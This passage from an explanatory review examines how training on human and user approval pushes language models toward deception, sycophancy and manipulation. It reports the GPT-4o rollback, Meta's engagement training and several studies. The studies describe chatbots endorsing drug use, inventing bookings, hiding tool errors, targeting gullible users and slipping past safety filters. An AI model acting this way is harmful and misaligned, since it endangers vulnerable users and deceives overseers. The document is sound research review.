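The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were intentional. They compared the work to a model organism, which in AI safety means a system built to have a problem so that researchers can study it. They had not instructed the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They considered the models' success in misleading people unintended because the flaws in the training rewards differed enough from the flaws of real evaluators.

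The researchers also defended their setup as realistic. People with little time cannot check every claim against a long document, so the researchers withheld the story from the reward model to imitate such people. Earlier research on helping people supervise AI had also used judges who could not read the whole story. The researchers justified shortening the stories by noting that common training software often truncates text. They accepted that leading AI companies might have enough computing power to avoid this, but thought that many other companies would not.

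The reply is more persuasive about the reward model than about the policy. Raters miss errors in long documents, and a reward model trained on their judgments will learn their mistakes. But the judges in the earlier research had help that this reward model lacked, such as verified quotations or a debate between opposing sides. And a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally train a model on questions while withholding most of the text it needed to answer them.

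Some real tasks are more like the experiment than a well-designed reading test is. People ask chatbots questions that the model doesn't have the information to answer, and raters cannot always check its answers. Training on raters' approval could then reward confidently inventing an answer over admitting ignorance. How often this happens depends on the questions, what the raters can check and whether they penalise invented evidence.

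The human results stand despite the criticism. Evaluators who could consult the passage and earned more for correct judgments still approved more wrong answers after RLHF. Training against a reward model that had little information had produced arguments that persuaded people who had more. This shows that the incentive Lang and colleagues described can affect real evaluators when information in training is severely limited.

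The study does not reliably estimate the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 24 points in both reading experiments, but the faults in training probably inflated this figure, and the effect in a commercial chatbot may not be of similar size. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the study shows much about how strongly models respond to that incentive when developers train them on paid raters' judgments.

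### Invented sources and misleading advice

Later research has looked for similar behaviour in other models. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) examined whether training after the base-model stage makes models invent more sources. The study used 900 questions about US court cases, scientific literature and medicine. Some questions had a well-known correct source, some had an obscure one, and some had none. Naboulsi compared 12 versions of publicly available models, from base models to fully trained ones.

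Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in models with further training. Asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in the trained models but reduced it in the three original base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the extra fabrication.

Naboulsi then built a simple automatic judge that used only superficial features of the citations and did not check whether the sources existed. It preferred the trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A rater who was impressed by a long list of sources and did not check them could make the same mistake.

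This fits the idea that training rewards answers for looking well supported, but other results count against it or have simpler explanations. Naboulsi predicted before collecting the data that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, and it did not. Models that have learned to follow instructions may also invent sources simply because the user asked for some. No human raters took part, and Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, so the study cannot show that approval caused the fabrication, and Naboulsi concludes only "possibly, but not proven".

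*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised both evaluators' satisfaction and the frequency of misleading language in a simulated shopping task. After training, more than 80% of responses received the highest rating, while empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) all became more common. This is weaker evidence of deception than a test of readers' beliefs, because counting such language does not show whether it misled anyone.

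In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some models on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after receiving advice, and others on ratings given once the customers had seen how their purchase turned out. In an online study with real people, participants made better choices and were more satisfied with the models trained on the later ratings. The timing of a rating can therefore affect how well a model serves people, even if the rater stays the same.

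## What do models learn when users' own ratings are the reward?

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. Williams and colleagues instead trained a model on the reactions of the users it was talking to. They simulated these users with other language models, so they could study advice about drugs and violence without putting anyone at risk.

### From conversation to update

A thumbs-up applies to a single response, but standard RLHF learns from choices between responses. The researchers therefore used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each response. KTO trains the model to make responses like those labeled good more likely and those labeled bad less likely.

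In each round, the current policy held thousands of conversations with simulated users, and a rating model instructed to take the user's point of view scored every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then updated the policy with KTO and began the next round with new users. They derived the feedback from scores because language models were very bad at following instructions to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, as real users do.

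The main experiments used Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model with some safety training, as the policy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and the policy never saw the same one twice in a training run, so it could not succeed by memorising replies. The researchers trained it until the ratings levelled off, then tested the version with the highest ratings, since a developer would probably release that one.

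The starting model rarely did anything harmful, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. KTO explores only by sampling the policy's own replies, so it has to start from something the policy already does, but that behaviour can be very rare because repeated rounds can amplify it. If a harmful reply starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each round multiplies its odds by e, the model will give that reply about 69% of the time after ten rounds.

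### Four settings

In the first setting, a chatbot therapist talked with each user about one of 12 problems, including gambling, anger, theft and drug use. The users wanted to give in to the problem, and the rating model's instructions described them as wanting the chatbot's approval. The chatbot learned to encourage them. It told a chef who had survived an overdose that taking a little heroin before a food critic's visit was a great idea. When a pharmacist with a lottery addiction thought of selling medicine from work to pay for tickets, the chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing.

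The second setting was the booking service, where the tool always failed and the user could not see the error. The rating model's instructions said that users dislike errors, so honest replies tended to score badly. The policy learned to invent bookings, cast doubt on users' plans, or carry on as if it had not tried to book anything, for instance by asking for more details. When one user asked about a film festival, the original model admitted to a technical problem, while the trained model claimed to have found a weekend pass for $50. The tool's error message included an instruction not to provide incorrect information. But the general instructions also said that users would not know about an error unless the model mentioned it, so the policy did not have to learn through training that it could hide the failure.

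In the third setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as trying online gambling. Another language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead after reading the policy's reply, and a random draw based on that estimate decided whether they did. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which tended to raise their later ratings. The policy learned to leave out the dangers, and users took the risky action much more often. One transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of their anti-rejection drug, and the policy suggested taking a little break. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling liberated, and the policy congratulated them.

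In the fourth setting, liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right users asked political questions and preferred answers that matched their ideology. The starting model already agreed with users often, and training strengthened this tendency. When a user asked whether violence was sometimes necessary for social change, the trained model praised Stalin and dismissed the deaths of others as necessary for greatness.

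The simulated users' preferences did not change in any of these settings. In the therapy and political conversations, users already wanted approval, and the policy learned to supply it. In the booking conversations, users wanted a booking and could not tell that none had been made. The advice setting came closest to rewarding the policy for changing the user who rated it, because a reply earned more if it altered what the user did next. Williams and colleagues call all of these behaviours feedback gaming, and reserve the term feedback tampering for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing a person's values so that the person gives higher ratings. Their experiments are evidence that a policy can learn to exploit weaknesses users already have, but they did not test whether it can learn to create new ones.

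Behavior learned in one setting sometimes carried over to another. A policy trained only to advise on risky actions consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tested it on the booking service.

### Two users in a hundred

Many people in therapy would give a higher rating to a reply that challenged a relapse than to one that endorsed it. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Susceptible users rewarded approval of the harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded advice against it. The model also saw notes about each user, similar to the memory that some chatbots keep between conversations. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

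Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give the other 98% appropriate advice. It treated the susceptible users about as badly as it did when they made up a larger share.

The researchers illustrated the effect by giving the trained policy two nearly identical versions of a user named Mateo, who had shouted at a colleague in his kitchen and then at his wife. When the notes described Mateo as independent, the policy praised him for facing the harm he was causing and offered to explore the reasons for his anger. When the notes described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family for being weak and told him to make them fear him.

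The idealised theory of RLHF predicts this kind of targeting. In that theory, the policy can set its probabilities separately for each prompt, and the notes are part of the prompt. A reply that pleases gullible users can therefore become more likely for them, however many independent users would dislike it. In practice, the share of susceptible users matters because a real model needs enough examples to learn the difference between the two groups. Williams and colleagues argue that this depends on the number of examples, not their proportion, just as a language model can learn about Paris from a very small share of its training text.

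Targeting also requires a way to tell users apart. In further experiments, half of the users were susceptible and the researchers varied the cues:

| What distinguished susceptible users | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| Clear hints in the user's message, with no notes | It targeted them, and learned to do so faster than with the original notes |
| Subtle hints in the message, with no notes | It struggled to tell them apart after one message, but not after two |
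| Nothing at the start, only how the user replied later | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others |
| Favourite colour in the notes, red or blue | It targeted users who liked red, and learned to do so faster than with the original notes |

The colour experiment makes it unlikely that the result arose because the word "gullible" implied that the user would be easy to exploit. If anything, the researchers suspect that the word made the safety-trained model more careful at first. A policy needs only a feature that correlates with a user's ratings, even if that feature is meaningless in itself.

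When both groups started with identical messages, 20% of conversations with users who didn't want encouragement were still harmful. Users who reward harmful advice can therefore affect what others receive. The overall share of susceptible users matters more when users are hard to tell apart. Suppose encouraging a harmful plan gains one point from a susceptible user and loses one from anyone else. If the policy can't distinguish between them, encouragement averages zero points when half of users are susceptible, but loses an average of 0.96 points when only 2% are. Without good cues to identify them, a small minority of susceptible users would have little power to make the policy harmful.

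### What averages and standard tests miss

A developer who watched average ratings would see nothing wrong with the targeted policy, because ratings would rise as each group got the replies it rewarded. Reading a few conversations might not reveal the problem either. Even if every reply to the susceptible 2% were harmful, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

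Standard safety tests were little better. The researchers ran two of the sycophancy tests that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023. One measures how much a user's suggested answer changes a model's accuracy on quiz questions, and the other how much a user's feelings about a text affect the model's assessment of it. The researchers also ran a test of how often a model produces at least one toxic ending when it completes the same sentence 25 times. Higher scores are worse on all three.

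| Policy | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in assessments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

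The policy that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original model on every test, and the policy that lied about bookings scored the same as the original. These tests contain no notes about gullible users and no failed bookings, so they do not prompt the behaviour that training reinforced.

Tests that included such cues would probably work better. In a discussion of the work, Williams and colleagues guessed that adding the susceptible users' traits to the standard prompts would produce much higher scores. But testers need to know which cues to add. The developer can look for harmful replies in its training conversations, which outside testers usually can't access.

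### Attempts to prevent the harm

The researchers first tried mixing general safety examples into each round of training, taken from two public collections of human judgments about harmful and harmless replies. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly in some settings. The therapy policy trained this way still encouraged users' harmful behaviour, but it scored better than the original model on all three standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

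The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before each update, whatever rating the user had given. For the filter, they tried a general question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using some of the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

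The filter did stop the booking policy from learning to claim false successes, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. After the same error in the film festival conversation, it said that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass. The advice sounded considerate because the user had already worried about the subtitles, but the policy never mentioned that the ticket search had failed.

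Filtering failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and political conversations, GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the harmful replies. By the end of training, it was removing almost all the therapy conversations, but the policy had still become harmful. Williams and colleagues explain that the policy could learn from the borderline replies that remained. Users rated the slightly more indulgent of these higher, and the policy extended the pattern to replies much worse than any it had trained on. A developer would therefore have to remove harmful examples and also make sure that users did not consistently prefer the worse of two acceptable replies. In these two settings, the filter would have been more useful for blocking replies before they reached users.

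In the booking and advice settings, the filter often missed the harm. It did so in the booking case even though its input included the error message and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. The researchers used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to measure how often the policy nudged users away from booking, but there they asked it specifically about nudging. The filter might have done better with the same question, but the researchers knew to ask it only because they had seen the behaviour.

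Carroll (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, compares the problem to whack-a-mole. If users still reward some form of manipulation, a developer who suppresses one form may find a subtler one in its place. The booking experiment is a clear example, but it is only one setting, and a better filter might have changed the outcome. An audience member asked whether a developer could identify susceptible users and leave them out of training. Carroll thought the model's own reasoning might help identify them, but had not tested this.

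### Reasons for doing what was rewarded

The researchers also looked at how a trained policy explained its advice. They asked a therapy policy, trained with users of whom 10% were susceptible, to write out its reasoning before each reply in a space the user would not see. Training had not included written reasoning, so it had not directly rewarded particular explanations.

The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes described a man who had never taken methamphetamine and thousands of doctors who were certain it would kill him. The policy recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. In one of them, it reasoned that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Thinking before answering almost never improved its advice. Yet when the researchers asked the same policy whether recommending substance use was ever excusable, it said no.

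Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for a conclusion one already favours. In rare cases, the policy instead wrote openly about exploiting a user's dependence. Neither kind of text proves that the policy intended to manipulate anyone, since a model's written reasoning may not describe the process that produced its answer. The instructions may also have encouraged elaborate justifications. Williams and colleagues had the policy question its goals repeatedly until it reached the "root" of its motivation, because simpler instructions had produced vague explanations.

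Howe and Carroll (2025) studied the effect more systematically in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They had the same Llama model write out its reasoning throughout training, then gave it principles that conflicted with what training had rewarded. Some versions had learned to answer harmful requests, and others to prefer safe bets, risky bets, immediate payments, or delayed payments. In all five settings, the model followed the principles less as training continued and increasingly twisted them to justify its answers. One version argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to oppose racism.

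The rewards in that study did not come from users, and preferring an immediate payment need not harm anyone. Motivated reasoning can therefore arise when a reward conflicts with instructions, whether or not the reward comes from users' ratings. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that first learned to follow written rules and then received rewards for breaking them. It also reports that the new rewards only partly eroded the models' trained character outside the targeted behaviour.

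### How far to trust simulated users

The feedback is the weakest part of the evidence. The rating model was instructed to reward approval of overspending, so it is not surprising that the policy learned to give it. The booking tool never worked, and simulated users who took risks had a good time, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The experiments cannot show how often real users would reward such replies.

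But the instructions to the rating model determined only some of the results. The policy learned from the ratings which users were susceptible and which cues to use, though the researchers had specified neither. They had expected the filter to prevent most of the harm and standard tests to detect that the policies had become harmful, but neither did. We learn more about training on user feedback from these findings than from the policy learning to please its users.

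In response to the objection about realism, Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show what can happen in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it happens. They also argue that only a small minority of real users would have to resemble the susceptible ones. Some people like hearing their views confirmed. Others rate a reply before its consequences appear or cannot see what the chatbot has done, and a few may deliberately reward harmful answers.

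The 2% experiment somewhat supports this argument, but real feedback is much sparser than simulated feedback. The rating model scored every conversation, whereas users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand. If 2% of users were susceptible and reacted at that rate, they would supply about 20 ratings for every million messages. That could still be enough on a large service if the ratings were consistent and the policy could recognise the users who gave them. Nobody knows whether real susceptible users meet those conditions.

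Williams and colleagues did not test real users because repeatedly training and releasing models would have been expensive and exposing vulnerable people to such advice would raise ethical problems. They cited Wen and colleagues' study of paid evaluators as support, reasoning that users should be easier to exploit because the model knows more about them. Chandna and colleagues found that the models in that study's reading task had seen only a fraction of each story, which weakens this support.

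The models' small size is a less serious limitation. The researchers found the same pattern in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, although they put less effort into tuning the training for these. Even the largest is small compared with the leading chatbots. A more capable model might find better ways to please users, but it might also start with stronger safety training.

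The experiments also do not show what happens when a model optimises for approval over a long relationship. Most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers tried training over as many as ten, but this became unstable and did not greatly increase harmful behaviour.

### When customers thank an agent that failed

A later experiment suggests that training on approval can also make a model less competent. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small Qwen3 models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) that worked as agents by day and trained each night on the day's apparently successful attempts. Language models again played the users.

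In one experiment, agents handled requests from airline and retail customers for 30 days. A separate model used each customer's final reaction to select conversations for training the agent. The customers could not see the company's database, so they often thanked the agent sincerely after it had failed to make the change they wanted. Only about 20% of the selected conversations had succeeded.

The larger agent's success rate on a set of test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. The nightly training itself may have caused some of this decline, because the rate also fell, to 13%, for agents trained only on real successes. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, which both kinds of agent had practised. Agents that learned from customers' reactions solved 2% of these, compared with 35% for those that learned from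 real outcomes. The smaller agent, which learned from fewer conversations, did not decline as much, and did no worse overall than its counterpart trained on real outcomes.

These customers, like the users of the failed booking service, rewarded work they could not check. But Kongsilp's agents mostly became worse at completing tasks instead of learning to deceive them, so ratings can be misleading even without any attempt to influence the person giving them. A likely reason for the difference is that Williams and colleagues' simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so hiding errors earned the policy better ratings, while Kongsilp's customers were often grateful anyway.

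Kongsilp also tested agents in a simulated shop, where customers knew whether they had received the right product. One version of the model that read reactions mistook polite remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" for approval, and three of five agents soon stopped buying anything. An improved version ignored most such remarks, and after two weeks four of five agents performed nearly as well as those trained on real outcomes. But by day 60 they had lost most of their gains, even though at least 90% of the attempts they learned from had succeeded. Kongsilp could not explain the decline. Letting customers see the outcome helped, but their reactions did not remain reliable for training.

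### Evidence from real people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested models with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on questions about public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured how often the models used manipulative tactics and whether participants changed their beliefs or decisions, including decisions with real stakes. They observed real people's reactions instead of using a language model to simulate them. But they did not train the models on participants' ratings, so the study cannot show whether rewarding approval would have made the tactics more common.

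Companies have trained models on real users' reactions, but usually alongside other rewards, so the effect of the users' ratings is hard to isolate. Causes are also hard to isolate in records of real conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with user feedback increasingly showed potential for disempowerment between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not determine whether this was because of changes in the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate.

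## What has happened when companies trained chatbots on users' reactions?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o. Its training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had started flattering people, confirming their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. GPT-4o may have learned from real users what Williams and colleagues' models learned from simulated ones.

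### The version that users preferred

OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them in one model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of a model's abilities, behaviour and safety, and experts try the model by hand. It also runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, choices between responses and patterns of use with those of users on the existing version. The April update did well in the automated tests and the A/B test, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

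*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and A/B tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH validated users too much and was too eager to keep them talking. Three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

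In OpenAI's own, milder account, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, the company released the update because users liked it, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

Users' approval therefore counted twice, once as a reward in training and again when OpenAI chose which model to release. Choosing the winner of an A/B test is like best-of-N selection among models instead of responses. If flattering models tend to win, this selection favours flattery even when none of the candidates was trained on ratings. The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward, because both depended on whether people liked the responses.

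After the full release, ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the flattery almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that the idea had potential. These users were checking for flattery and sharing what they found, whereas someone in an A/B test sees only their own conversations and may not know that the model praises everyone.

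OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem. It began restoring an earlier version the next day, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

### What caused the flattery?

OpenAI is in a position to know what it changed, which tests it ran and why it released the model, but it was less certain why the model became sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

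A modest change in the weights of two rewards can greatly change how often a model flatters users. Suppose that the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If it has 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. In the idealised theory of RLHF, with β = 5, training would cut flattery from 30% of responses to 5% at the 80% weight and raise it to 54% at the 60% weight.

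Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI teams that examined HH reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. The obvious test would be to train the same update without the thumbs reward and compare the two models. OpenAI has not published such a comparison or the weight it gave the ratings.

It is unclear how new the thumbs reward was. In its first statement, on 29 April, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as something it already used to teach its models, but on 2 May it called the reward an additional signal. The company may have started using the ratings in a new way or given them more weight.

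The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the restored version among them. If the thumbs reward first appeared in the April update, it cannot explain the earlier flattery.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce the known limitations of even small updates. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when training on feedback.

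Outsiders cannot easily check whether these measures worked. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, had not arranged independent verification, and had not disclosed the benchmarks it used to decide when a model was ready for release.

The harm is also hard to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. These cases cannot show how many crises the chatbot caused or how much the April update contributed. In at least one fatal case, the conversations began before the update.

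### Training companions to hold people's attention

Meta has published more detail about a product designed to keep people talking. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers started from Llama 3.1 and released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

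The researchers wanted to increase two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods during a test in which a user engaged with the characters at all. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who engaged at least once. Neither measure can score a single response, so the researchers trained reward models to do that.

The main model was a preference model, trained on annotators' choices of which of two responses was more engaging. Auxiliary models predicted whether real users would continue the conversation within ten minutes, add a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. The researchers combined these predictions with the preference score, but treated them as secondary because user reactions were noisy even after extensive filtering.

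They kept only the predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation, and used them only to select training examples. For each prompt, a model wrote several responses, and these predictions determined which one the chatbot would learn to imitate. In the reinforcement learning stage, where optimisation pressure is harder to control, the reward came from the preference model.

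The two predictions had generally agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. But as direct rewards for individual responses, they had several faults:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but rewarded the final answer, so the reward would favour long answers over useful questions.
- Thumbs-ups tended to come at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good-nights. The researchers connected this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. It also resembles the affectionate sign-offs that Han and colleagues found.
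- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the activity instead of judging the response.
- Reactions often reflected how satisfied the user already was, not the quality of the latest response.

Users still influenced reinforcement learning even though the team kept these predictions out of it. Annotators still judged how engaging responses were, and the prompts came from users' conversations. In one A/B test, training on prompts from conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from older versions. The team also chose training methods based on users' behaviour, switching to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because it increased breadth by 1.5%.

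### More engagement, with little evidence about harm

Meta tested each new version for seven days on randomly assigned users. The table shows the change in engagement compared with the version then in use. An asterisk marks results whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | +1.7%* | +1.4% |
| 10 | +2.1%* | +3.8%* |
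| 11 | +4.5%* | +18.2%* |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9%* |
| 13 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* |
| 14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0%* |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions increased both measures, but the estimate for version 8's breadth is slightly negative. Only four versions have clear gains on both. Some gains came from new features. Image generation accounted for version 9's increase in breadth, and the ability to send images without being asked was the main reason for version 10's.

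Version 12 did worse because training had exploited errors in the reward model. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a much higher rate than for most versions. On internal prompts it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time, and real users engaged less deeply. The team then adopted a limit of 65% for such comparisons. But version 14, which produced the largest gain in breadth, reached 68.1%, so the limit is only a rough guide.

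Before each release, Meta ran automated safety checks and had people try to provoke harmful responses. It also tracked the model's style. The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and the share with a preachy tone fell. A less preachy chatbot may give fewer needless lectures, but it may also object less often when a user is about to do something harmful. The researchers did not report any measure of sycophancy, emotional dependence or users' well-being, so a 19% increase in depth could mean that people enjoyed the conversations more or that they found it harder to stop.

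These reports support Williams and colleagues' simulations on their weakest point, the source of the feedback. Nobody instructed the users of ChatGPT or Meta's characters to reward flattery, and both companies concluded that thumbs-ups can favour it. The April update also passed its tests, much as the simulated therapist had. But neither company has published evidence that its model learned to identify susceptible users and treat them differently, which was the most worrying result of the simulations. Checking for this would require conversations and ratings that only the companies have.

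### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a less validating model, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, within 24 hours the company let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again. Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* reported that Altman admitted underestimating how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, and said OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to keep it.

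*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One person had used GPT-4o as a creative partner in their business and lost it without notice. Another said it had saved them from anxiety and depression. Others objected to losing the choice: "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

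*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among the posts that gave one or more reasons for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, and 42% asked for access. Many campaigners also objected to a system that could move sensitive conversations to a model the user had not chosen.

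A language model sorted the posts in Wu's study into these categories, and checks of its accuracy are incomplete. Both studies covered only people who used the campaign's hashtag, so they show why campaigners wanted GPT-4o, not what most users thought.

The 2026 paper *Empathy Is Not What Changed* relays a different view of the campaign, from a researcher who warned that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. Such a model would benefit from its influence on people.

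But people also protest when a company discontinues software they rely on, so opposing a model's withdrawal is not evidence of manipulation. Many campaigners gave reasons that would make sense even if GPT-4o had never flattered anyone, and nobody has shown whether the qualities they missed came from training on user feedback. Still, people may value a model that is bad for some of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

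The campaign was part of a second level of selection, above training, that determines which whole models stay available. OpenAI made the decision, but users influenced it through their complaints, subscriptions and choice of model. Selection at this level gives extra influence to people with strong feelings. A mildly satisfied user and a devoted one can each press thumbs-up, but the devoted user is much more likely to campaign for the model.

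### GPT-4o's withdrawal and its successors

That influence had limits. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The figure probably understates how popular it was among people who had the choice, since free users had lost access the previous August. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users the previous autumn, so 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

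The campaign resumed, with a petition gaining more than 20,000 signatures and some users reportedly writing to OpenAI's investors, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would remain available and how much notice users would get. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, although business and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom chatbots until 3 April.

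In February OpenAI also withdrew the developer version that was updated along with ChatGPT, though developers could still use older versions in their own software. In October, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that the campaign to save GPT-4o was still active. One supporter had proposed that OpenAI release the model's parameters so that people could preserve it without the company running it. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date developers will lose access too.

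ChatGPT no longer offers GPT-4o, but it has kept some of what people liked about the model. OpenAI says that feedback from users who wanted GPT-4o back directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose warmth and enthusiasm users can adjust. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to give users what they liked. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, but a company that copies what users miss about an old model may also copy whatever made them overrate it.

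## Does it help if someone other than the person influenced does the judging?

A company that distrusts its users' ratings can have someone or something else judge the answers. If flattery is rewarded because the person being flattered is also the judge, using a different judge should reduce it. Shapira and colleagues similarly conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also label the responses.

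### The conjecture about who labels

A rater who knows the user is wrong might still prefer agreement to a correction because agreeing seems kinder. Or the rater may share the user's false belief, so the agreeing answer looks correct. Shapira and colleagues call this second effect self-agreement, which should be strongest when raters label answers to their own prompts, since they then hold whatever beliefs the prompts express.

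Suppose raters who hold a misconception choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and other raters choose that answer 40% of the time. If the people who wrote the prompts hold the misconception and do the labelling, the agreeing answer is chosen in 80% of comparisons. If independent raters do it and one in five shares the misconception, the figure falls to 48%, so a reward model would slightly favour the correction. If nine in ten share it, the figure is still 76%, so independent labelling would help least with the most widespread mistakes.

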